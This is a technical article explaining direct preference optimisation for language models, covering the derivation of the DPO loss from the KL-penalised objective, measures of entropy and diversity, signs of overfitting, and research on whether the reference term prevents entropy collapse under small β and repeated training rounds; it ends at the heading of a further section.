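# Entropy collapse and overfitting in direct preference optimisation of language models

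## How DPO works, and what entropy collapse and overfitting mean

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a record of which response a judge preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO needs no scoring model and generates no text during training. Developers still use it. In *Lecture 6*, part of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 as 2025 models trained with DPO or a close variant. He describes DPO as a path to a good model, but not to the best one.

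A team might collect a few thousand such comparisons from its own users. This is a small set compared with the public collection of 170,000 dialogues that Rafailov and colleagues used. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) puts the DPO data for two versions of Olmo 3 at roughly 200,000 and 260,000 pairs. Because DPO measures every change against a frozen copy of the starting model, the team may hope that its trained model will keep giving varied answers. It may also worry that the model will memorise these comparisons and miss the preference behind them.

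### From preference pairs to a loss

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$, written $\pi(y\mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is tiny for a long response, so researchers work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

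DPO usually follows supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability the model gives to each token in a set of good example responses. DPO then trains one copy of the fine-tuned model and keeps a frozen copy as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Where no suitable fine-tuned model exists, Rafailov and colleagues make one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone.

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about where preferences come from, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

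$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%, but no finite lead raises it to 100%. These predictions depend only on the difference in rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

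RLHF fits a reward function to the pairs and then looks for the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average, over responses sampled from the trained model, of the log of the ratio between each response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. If a model always gave one particular answer, and the reference gave that answer one time in a hundred, the divergence would be $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly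 the divergence is penalised. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward function is accurate, and preserves variety by stopping the model from settling on a single high-reward answer.

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation of DPO begins there. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Since $r/\beta$ is the log of $e^{r/\beta}$, the two terms merge into one log ratio, with $\pi$ on top and $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ below. If the lower part were a probability distribution, the average would be a KL divergence. It does not sum to 1, so one divides it by its own sum over all responses, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Call the result $\pi^*$. The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)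 - \log Z(x)$. The model being trained has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide (Gibbs' inequality). The best model is therefore

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and grows more steeply when $\beta$ is small.

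Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the problem by solving the same formula for the reward. Let $\rho_*(y)$ stand for the log ratio of a response, that is, the log of $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Then

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\rho_*(y) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the preference probability that contains two models and no separate reward function. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, so that the log ratio $\rho_*$ becomes $\rho_\theta$. Take minus the log of the probability that the formula gives to the judge's actual choice, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

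$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,\rho_\theta(y_l)\big).$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. The two terms inside the brackets are the implicit rewards of the two responses, and their difference is the margin, $m$, so the loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$.

RLHF estimates the model's KL divergence from the reference on freshly sampled text and penalises it. DPO never computes this divergence. It uses the reference model only for the log-probabilities of the two responses in each pair, which is why Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the KL constraint as implicit. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum when preferences are known, but minimising the DPO loss on a finite set of pairs need not reach it.

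### One pair in numbers

In an example with $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original paper, the reference model assigns a log-probability of −80 to the chosen response and −75 to the rejected one. (The reference model may well assign a higher probability to the response that judges reject.) Before training, the model being trained is identical to the reference, so both log ratios and the margin are zero, and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If training changes the log-probabilities to −78 for the chosen response and −85 for the rejected one, the log ratios become +2 and −10, the implicit rewards become 0.2 and −1.0, and the margin becomes 1.2. The loss falls to 0.26.

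The gradient shows what happens next:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

A training step follows the negative of this gradient, so it pushes the chosen log-probability up and the rejected one down. The strength of the push depends on the weight $\sigma(-m)$, which is the probability of the wrong order under the current implicit rewards. This weight starts at one half, approaches 1 for a pair that the model ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin, and shrinks towards zero as the model fits the pair well.

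| Margin | Loss | Weight | Log-ratio gap needed at β = 0.1 | Log-ratio gap needed at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 46 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 100 | 20 |

The last two columns show the effect of $\beta$. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must rise by a factor of $e^{46}$, about $10^{20}$, to bring the loss on a pair down to 0.01. When $\beta$ is 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, a factor of about 10,000 is enough. With a larger $\beta$, the model reaches the same loss while moving far less from the reference.

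Rafailov and colleagues warn that removing the weight can make the model degenerate. Unlikelihood training, which raises one log-probability and lowers the other without such a weight, produced summaries that degenerated into the word "when" repeated for line after line. The weight limits the updates but stays positive at every finite margin, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly still contributes a small update in the same direction.

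The loss also depends only on the margin. Suppose the chosen response in the example had fallen to −84 and the rejected one to −91. The log ratios would be −4 and −16, so the margin would again be 1.2 and the loss would be the same, even though the chosen response would be about 55 times less likely than before training. Lambert points out this risk and notes that it occurs in a training run of a small Olmo model.

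### Entropy, and what it leaves out

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For the next token it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\pi(v\mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written; *HTPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, uses this form. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. If one of the two has 99% of the probability, the entropy is 0.06. Ordinary model output is mostly of the second sort. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured it for Qwen3-8B, an open model, on competition mathematics: about half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. An average over tokens therefore says most about the minority of places where the text could have gone another way.

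Applying the same formula to whole responses gives the entropy per response. It equals the sum of the token entropies along a response, averaged over responses sampled from the model, so it depends on response length. Token entropies averaging 0.5 over 50 tokens sum to 25, while those averaging 0.2 over 200 tokens sum to 40. If training lengthens a model's answers, entropy per token can therefore fall while entropy per response rises.

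Entropy collapse is a large fall in entropy during training, after which repeated samples for the same prompt are nearly identical. The term is common in work on reinforcement learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a sharp drop early in training without intervention, and reports that a small explicit KL penalty, computed during training, was among the measures that lessened it.

Lower entropy can be harmless, because it can result from better accuracy alone. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) points out that, on tasks with right and wrong answers, total entropy is close to the average of the entropy among correct and incorrect responses, weighted by accuracy, and that incorrect responses are usually several times more varied. Suppose entropy is 10 among correct responses and 40 among incorrect ones. If accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, total entropy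 falls from about 25 to 13, even though the correct responses remain just as varied.

Entropy also doesn't show what kind of variety a model has, since ten paraphrases of one idea count as ten different responses. Researchers therefore also score the text itself for lexical diversity (variety of wording) and semantic diversity (variety of meaning). Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, compute lexical diversity as the share of word sequences that are unique. To measure semantic diversity, researchers usually convert each text into a vector with a separate neural network and average the distances between pairs of vectors. Karouzos and colleagues also use the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different responses a batch contains. For sixteen samples, the score is 1 if all are identical and 16 if they have nothing in common.

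Diversity can be measured per input, by comparing several responses to the same prompt, or across inputs, by comparing single responses to many prompts. Entropy collapse concerns per-input diversity. Guo and colleagues measured across-input diversity, which could still look high for a model that always gives the same response to a given prompt.

These scores often disagree. Guo and colleagues found that DPO gave an OLMo model's stories a richer vocabulary but more uniform sentence structure. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuned models with DPO-trained models of the same families on 100 creative-writing prompts. After DPO, lexical diversity was 1.12 standard deviations higher, but diversity of content, as rated by another language model, was 1.61 lower. When variety was weighted by story quality, the DPO-trained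 models scored 0.96 higher. Even measures based only on word counts can disagree. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026), a study of training on machine-written text, reports a range of settings in which models use fewer distinct words while their most common word becomes less dominant. The claim that DPO "reduces diversity" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which measure was used.

On mathematics and code, many papers instead report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If each sample is right with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, which is 83% at $p = 0.2$ and $k = 8$. In practice, researchers draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate pass@k as $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Substituting the observed success rate $c/n$ for $p$ in the simpler formula would consistently underestimate pass@k, as *Evaluating Large Language Models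 Trained on Code* (2021) explains.

Pass@k can fall when a model's successes become concentrated on fewer problems, even if pass@1 rises. Take two problems on which a model succeeds half the time. Its average pass@1 is 50% and its pass@8 is above 99%. If training moves the success rates to 100% and 10%, pass@1 rises to 55% while pass@8 falls to 78%. Pass@k does not measure how the correct answers differ from one another, since the formula contains only $p$. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, give an example outside DPO. They trained a small model on school arithmetic, once with reinforcement learning and once by fine-tuning on its own shortest correct solutions. Pass@8 was 91% for both, but token entropy fell by 0.055 with reinforcement learning and rose by 0.028 with fine-tuning, and the correct solutions from reinforcement learning were about 15% less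 varied in wording. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) found that pushing a base model towards high entropy did not raise its pass@k, and that a lower-entropy setting did better on mathematics and coding.

### Three signs of overfitting

A model overfits when it matches its training pairs more closely than the underlying preferences warrant. If seven judges in ten would pick the chosen response, the margin that matches their preferences is $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. But if only one judge labelled the pair, the data doesn't show that three in ten would have disagreed. Researchers use "overfitting" in DPO to describe at least three different observations.

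The standard sign of overfitting is a gap between training and held-out accuracy. Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward (a positive margin). To measure the gap, the team would set aside some of its pairs and compare the two figures. The held-out pairs have to come from the same source as the training pairs, because a change of subject can also produce a gap. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, cite an experiment in which the implicit reward did as well as a separately trained reward model on familiar data, but was on average 3% less accurate than that model across five unfamiliar settings. This is evidence of weak generalisation, but not necessarily of memorised pairs.

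The margin can also keep growing. One might expect this because, as the table above shows, the loss always falls a little further when the margin widens. This growth can continue long after accuracy on the training pairs reaches 100%, meaning that every pair is in the right order. By itself, it shows that the model is moving away from the reference on those responses, but not that anything a user would notice has become worse.

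The remaining sign, and the one users notice, is a fall in the quality of the generated text. Researchers speak of over-optimisation when the training objective keeps improving while true quality declines. Rafailov and colleagues saw a slight decline in quality late in training on dialogue and asked whether it was over-optimisation, but did not settle the question. Quality is also the hardest sign to measure, because someone has to judge it. In the same paper, the language model GPT-4 stood in for human judges, and its verdicts changed with the wording of its instructions. Humans preferred DPO summaries to those of a rival method 58% of the time; GPT-4 did so 47% of the time under a simple instruction and 54% under one that asked for concision. A drop of a few points in such a preference rate could come from memorised pairs, a drift towards a style the judge dislikes, or noise.

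### The two claims

One argument for DPO is that its reference term keeps outputs varied and so prevents entropy collapse. Rafailov and colleagues made this argument about the explicit penalty in the RLHF objective, from which DPO inherits its reference model. Shypula and colleagues write that, in theory, training with a KL penalty should preserve some of the original model's diversity. Xiao and colleagues, drawing on earlier experiments, say that regularisation towards the reference model is necessary because without it a model is prone to give extreme probabilities to a few tokens and degenerate.

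Xiao and colleagues describe overfitting to the preference pairs as a known property of DPO. They trace two weaknesses to it, sensitivity to wrongly labelled pairs and poor performance on prompts unlike those in training. Overfitting is a greater concern for a team with only a few thousand pairs, because each pair has more influence on the result and training on the whole set many times takes little compute.

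Overfitting and entropy collapse could occur separately. A model might memorise its training pairs and still answer other prompts in many different ways, or it might rank new pairs correctly while giving every user the same reply.

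## What the reference term guarantees when preferences are known exactly

Suppose the team has unlimited data, and so knows exactly what share of judges prefers each response in every possible pair of responses to a prompt. Suppose also that no share is 0% or 100%, the Bradley-Terry model fits them all, and training reaches the lowest possible loss. The model cannot overfit, because the training data contain nothing beyond the underlying preferences. Any loss of entropy must therefore come from the objective.

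Under these conditions DPO has a definite stopping point. Let a share $p$ of judges prefer $y$ to $y'$. Some training examples then mark $y$ as chosen and the rest mark $y'$, so the average loss at a margin $m$ in favour of $y$ is

$$-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m).$$

The slope of the loss is $\sigma(m)-p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m)=p$, at a margin of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For an 80/20 preference this is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. A wider margin raises the loss, because it increases the loss on judgments for $y'$ by more than it reduces the loss on judgments for $y$. Every pair has such a margin, and the probabilities must sum to 1, so only one model fits them all. That model is the $\pi^*$ derived above, which gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.

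Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in their survey of preference training, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at this optimum, not during the training that leads to it. The ideal case is therefore the most favourable one for the reference term.

### One coefficient with two effects

The KL penalty is really two terms. Expanding the logarithm of the ratio gives

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

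Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy per response, so the objective is higher when the model's responses are more varied. The other term, the cross-entropy, lowers the objective and is large when the trained model often gives responses that are improbable under the reference.

In DPO, a single $\beta$ multiplies both the entropy bonus and the cross-entropy cost. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proposes separate coefficients, $\alpha$ for the entropy bonus and $\beta$ for the cross-entropy cost. The optimum is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r/\alpha}$, and DPO is the special case $\alpha=\beta$.

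As an example of the coupling's effect, suppose a reference model gives $y'$ ten times as often as $y$, while 80% of judges prefer $y$. DPO with $\beta=0.1$ produces odds of about 100,000 to 1 for $y$. With $\beta=1$ the odds are 4 to 10, so the model gives $y$ only 29% of the time. Separate coefficients of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ result in 76%, close to the judges' 80%. DPO could also reach 76% on this pair with $\beta$ at about 0.4, but that setting would turn an 80/20 preference into 97/3 wherever the reference gives both responses equally often.

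### The case for protection

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, offer a proof that the penalty prevents collapse. They train one model to write flawed reasoning steps and another to catch them, and add a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to keep this contest stable. In an appendix, they analyse the KL-penalised objective by itself. The split above shows that this objective is strictly concave, so it has a single maximum, which has the same form as $\pi^*$.

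An exponential is always positive, so the optimal model gives some probability to every response that the reference does. Juneja and colleagues title this result "Avoidance of Mode Collapse" and conclude that the model cannot become deterministic or produce only a few outputs. DPO has the same optimum when preferences are known, so the guarantee also applies to DPO. It assumes that the reference has full support, meaning that it gives every response some probability. This assumption is easy to meet because a language model's output layer normally gives every token some probability.

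How much probability does a response keep? $Z(x)$ can be no larger than $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward of any response, and so

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\ge\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-(r_{\max}-r(x,y))/\beta}.$$

If judges prefer the best response over a response $y$ by four to one, $y$ keeps at least a quarter of its reference probability at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.1$ the guaranteed fraction is about one millionth, and at $\beta=0.01$ it is about $10^{-60}$. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward outputs as $\beta$ approaches zero. They prove that no response loses all its probability, which is a much weaker property than variety in the responses a user would see.

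### Preferences raised to the power 1/β

The case against protection uses the same formula. Slocum and colleagues consider a population of judges, a share $p(y)$ of whom prefer $y$ to the only alternative, $y'$. Their Proposition 3.1 gives the optimum of both RLHF and DPO as

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p(y)^{1/\beta}.$$

The proof begins with the best-fitting rewards, which reproduce the judges' split exactly, so $p(y) = e^{r(y)}/(e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y')})$. The denominator is the same for both responses, so replacing $e^{r(y)}$ with $p(y)$ in the formula for $\pi^*$ changes only the normalising constant and leaves the exponent $1/\beta$ unchanged.

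When $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 10, and $p(y)^{10}$ is the chance that ten random judges all prefer $y$. One could sample from the optimal model by drawing a response from the reference and asking ten random judges to compare it with the alternative. If all ten favour the response, one keeps it; otherwise, one starts again. With an 80/20 split, the majority response passes this test about 11% of the time and the minority response about once in ten million attempts.

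The table gives results for two responses that the reference model produces equally often. Entropy is in bits (base-2 logarithms), so the reference model's entropy is exactly 1, or 0.69 with the natural logarithms used earlier.

| β | Majority response, 80/20 preference | Entropy in bits | Majority response, 55/45 preference | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.92 | 52.5% | 1.00 |
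| 1 | 80% | 0.72 | 55% | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 0.32 | 60% | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 0.00002 | 88% | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | over 99.9999% | under 0.000001 | over 99.9999% | under 0.000001 |

At $\beta=1$ the model's outputs match the judges' split. Slocum and colleagues put the values developers use between 0.01 and 0.1, where an 80/20 preference leaves almost no entropy. Even a 55/45 preference removes nearly half of the entropy at $\beta=0.1$ and almost all of it at $\beta=0.01$.

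The row for $\beta=0.1$ also shows how a policy can have both full support and near-zero entropy. The minority response still has positive probability, but a user would see it only about once in a million samples. It adds about 0.00002 bits to the entropy, because an outcome with probability $p$ contributes $p\log_2(1/p)$, which shrinks almost as fast as $p$.

The penalty is too small to prevent this. Switching from an even split to always giving $y$ raises the average reward by 0.69, half of the 1.39 difference in reward between the two responses. It also raises the KL divergence by $\log 2$, or 0.69, but at $\beta=0.1$ this increases the penalty by only 0.07.

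Entropy collapse can happen in DPO without any overfitting. The model's implicit rewards correctly predict that 80% of judges will prefer $y$, so no test on held-out pairs would reveal a problem, even though the model gives nearly every user the same response.

### More than two responses

Language models choose among far more than two responses, so Slocum and colleagues replace $p(y)$ with the share of people who like $y$ best, assuming that an extension of Bradley-Terry to many options holds. They imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four answers receive 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. With a uniform reference and $\beta=0.1$, the formula gives the leading answer a probability of 99.996%. Entropy falls from 1.68 bits in the survey distribution to less than 0.001 bits in the model's.

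They also suggest that the optimum would put nearly all the probability on one of two synonyms, even if people only barely prefer it. Whether this happens depends on $\beta$. A 51/49 preference becomes 60/40 at $\beta=0.1$, which is hardly collapse, and 98/2 at $\beta=0.01$.

For a rough estimate over whole responses, suppose that the reference spreads its probability evenly over a very large number of responses, and that their rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. The optimum then has a KL divergence of about $s^2/(2\beta^2)$ from the reference, and its entropy is lower by the same amount because the reference is even. If the typical preference between two responses is 60/40, $s$ is about 0.3, and at $\beta=0.1$ the entropy falls by 4.5 in natural-log units. A short answer with an entropy of 25, as in the 50-token example above, would keep most of its variety. If the typical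 preference is 80/20, $s$ is about 1 and the formula gives a fall of 50, which is twice the answer's entropy. The formula no longer holds at that point, and the model concentrates on a handful of top responses. The variety of the optimum therefore depends on the size of the reward differences relative to $\beta$, not on $\beta$ alone.

### What the model inherits from the reference

The examples so far mostly assume a uniform reference, which no real language model provides. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) find that with a KL penalty, the optimum reproduces the judges' preferences only if $\beta=1$ and the reference is uniform. Otherwise the optimum inherits the reference's bias, even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't remove the bias.

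In the extreme case, called preference collapse, the reference gives one of two responses almost all the probability, and the trained model almost never produces the other. The lost response can be the one most judges prefer. Suppose 80% of judges prefer $y$, but the reference produces $y'$ 99 times as often. At $\beta=1$, the trained model produces $y$ only 4% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, the preference outweighs the reference, and the model produces $y$ 99.99% of the time.

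To find out how often references are this lopsided, Xiao, Li and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared their probabilities. One response usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is part of the cause, because every additional token lowers a response's probability. This weakens the comparison as evidence about lost opinions, because a long answer may be far less probable than a particular short one even though the model may often express the same view across thousands of other long answers.

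GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study the optimum through the ratio between two responses:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

If the reference model gives two responses equally often, their relative probability under the optimal policy depends only on the reward gap and $\beta$. A gap of 0.1 at $\beta=0.001$, a value common in reinforcement learning, makes the better response more than $10^{43}$ times as likely. This figure doesn't carry over to DPO, because the Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale of DPO's rewards. On that scale, a gap of 0.1 means that the better response is preferred 52.5% of the time, and at $\beta=0.1$ it becomes only 2.7 times as likely as the other.

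If two responses have equal rewards, as two correct solutions to a mathematics problem do, the last term vanishes and the optimal model keeps the reference's ratio between their probabilities. A correct answer that the reference gives 15 times less often than another stays 15 times less likely at every $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this a failure of diversity because they require every high-reward response to have a high probability. Under the definition of entropy collapse used here, it is closer to protection against collapse, since the optimal model is exactly as varied among equally good answers as the reference was.

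When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, one value of $\beta$ makes two responses equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, where the lower-reward response has the higher reference log-probability, −4.05 against −5.95. The two responses are equally likely at $\beta = 0.25/1.90 \approx 0.13$. At $\beta=0.15$ the lower-reward response is still slightly more likely. The higher-reward response is 1.8 times as likely as the other at $\beta=0.10$, and about ten billion times as likely at $\beta=0.01$. Lowering $\beta$ from a high value can therefore increase entropy at first, while reward and reference offset each other, before reducing it to almost nothing.

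GX-Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, rather than DPO, to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to answer either "1" or "2", with equal rewards for both. Across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one run ended with the model giving only one answer, usually the "1" that the untrained model already favoured. With equal rewards, the optimum given by the formula would keep the original ratio between the two answers, so unless the untrained model hardly ever wrote "2", training removed more variety than the objective called for.

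### Whether the penalty is to blame

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising average reward, and that the penalty, if tuned well, only opposes that pressure.

An example from Xiao, Li and colleagues supports this second view. If 51% of people prefer one response, a model that maximises reward without a penalty gives that response every time. With a KL penalty at $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that gives both responses equally often, the optimal model gives it 60% of the time, so the penalty prevents total collapse. Slocum and colleagues' complaint is better read as being about the shared coefficient, because a developer who wants more entropy from DPO must also accept a stronger pull towards the reference.

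One also cannot drop the reference. Xiao, Li and colleagues prove that an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 1 makes the optimum match the judges' preferences. But when they trained OPT-1.3B with this bonus alone, it stopped producing readable text. Most strings of tokens are meaningless, and the cross-entropy penalty keeps their probability low.

### Sharpening as a remedy for noise

The argument so far assumes that the model should match the judges' split, but often it shouldn't. Suppose everyone would agree on careful reflection that $y$ is better, but one judgment in five is a mistake. The data would show an 80/20 preference, and a model that matched it would give the worse response a fifth of the time. At the optimum of the objective with $\beta=0.1$ and a reference that gives both responses equal probability, the model would give the worse response about once in a million times.

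Slocum and colleagues make this point against their own proposal. They compare the sharpening to a majority vote, which removes random errors, and suggest this may explain why their models performed worse when they raised the entropy coefficient too far. Judges disagreed on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, the dataset used in the paper, and Slocum and colleagues cite work attributing much of that disagreement to noise.

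The trouble is that DPO receives the same 80/20 record whether one judge in five slipped or one person in five has different tastes. For a question of fact, a small $\beta$ gives the better model. For a request for a story or a view on income inequality, it removes answers that a substantial minority wanted. DPO normally applies one $\beta$ to both kinds of prompt. (Preferring one story to another also doesn't mean wanting to receive it every time, so even a unanimous judgment is weak grounds for a model that tells only one.)

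### A condition on the reference model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, dispute the claim that the two methods share an objective. They argue that the derivation of DPO assumes that the best RLHF model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the dispreferred one. Write $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ for the reference model's log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. From the ratio formula, the assumption holds only if

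$$\ell_w-\ell_l \;>\; -\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

For the earlier pair, with reference log-probabilities of −80 for the chosen response and −75 for the rejected one, the left side is −5. If 80% of judges prefer the chosen response, the right side is −13.9 at $\beta=0.1$ and the condition holds. At $\beta=0.5$ the right side is −2.8 and the condition fails, so the optimal model is about nine times as likely to produce the rejected response as the chosen one. Raising $\beta$ to preserve entropy therefore makes the condition harder to satisfy.

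Yang and colleagues prove that where the condition fails, DPO rewards improvement relative to the reference instead of a correct ranking. If training narrows the gap in this pair from −5 to −3, the loss falls, the margin is positive, and the usual accuracy measure counts the pair as correctly ranked. But the model is still 20 times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one.

Their theorem states that the two methods pursue equivalent objectives if and only if the condition holds for every pair. This requirement is too strong when preferences are known exactly, because the average loss at the start of this section is lowest when the margin equals the true reward gap, whichever response the reference favours, and the RLHF optimum has that same margin. The two methods differ when every judgment of a pair favours the same response, since the DPO loss then has no minimum at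 a finite margin. In the ideal case, the condition determines which response ranks first but does not constrain entropy.

### Training again from the new model

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes a single round of training. Teams often run several, collecting new comparisons each time, and some replace the reference with the latest model. By Proposition 3.1, the model after one round is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,p^{1/\beta}$. If this model becomes the new reference and the preferences stay the same, the next round multiplies by $p^{1/\beta}$ again, so after $T$ rounds the exponent is $T/\beta$. Ten rounds at $\beta=1$, the setting that reproduced the judges' 80/20 split, give the same 99.9999% as one round at $\beta=0.1$. If a team retrained every month at $\beta=0.5$, using the previous month's model as the reference, a year of training would have the same effect as a single round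 at $\beta$ of about 0.04. Each round would look cautious because the model would stay close to its predecessor.

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result. They mainly study Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that trains towards a fixed target with a squared error, and report that a parallel analysis of DPO gives the same qualitative conclusions. If preferences form a consistent ranking and each new model fully replaces the reference, then after some point entropy falls in every round and tends to zero.

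Keeping part of the original model in the reference prevents complete collapse. Chen and colleagues blend the current model with the original by multiplying their probabilities, raised to the powers $w$ and $1-w$ respectively. In DPO's ideal case, the rounds then converge to the optimum of a single round with coefficient $\beta(1-w)$. With $w=0.9$ and $\beta=1$, for example, they converge to the single-round optimum for $\beta=0.1$. The resulting model becomes more concentrated as $w$ approaches 1. For IPO, Chen and colleagues find that drawing more of the compared responses from the current model also makes the result more concentrated.

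Preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, can cause a different failure, in which the model keeps shifting its favourite and never settles. The Bradley-Terry model rules out such circles, but Chen and colleagues obtained some from HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated responses, by comparing different pairs on different qualities. They iterated the IPO formula for 3,000 rounds on 118 circular sets of four responses and 4,924 consistently ranked ones. Putting more weight on the current model, or weakening the pull towards the reference, made the circular sets oscillate more strongly and brought entropy close to zero in the ranked ones. Each calculation used four fixed responses and no language model was trained, so the results illustrate the mathematics but do not show how many rounds a real model would take to collapse.

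## Why a finite set of pairs can defeat the reference term

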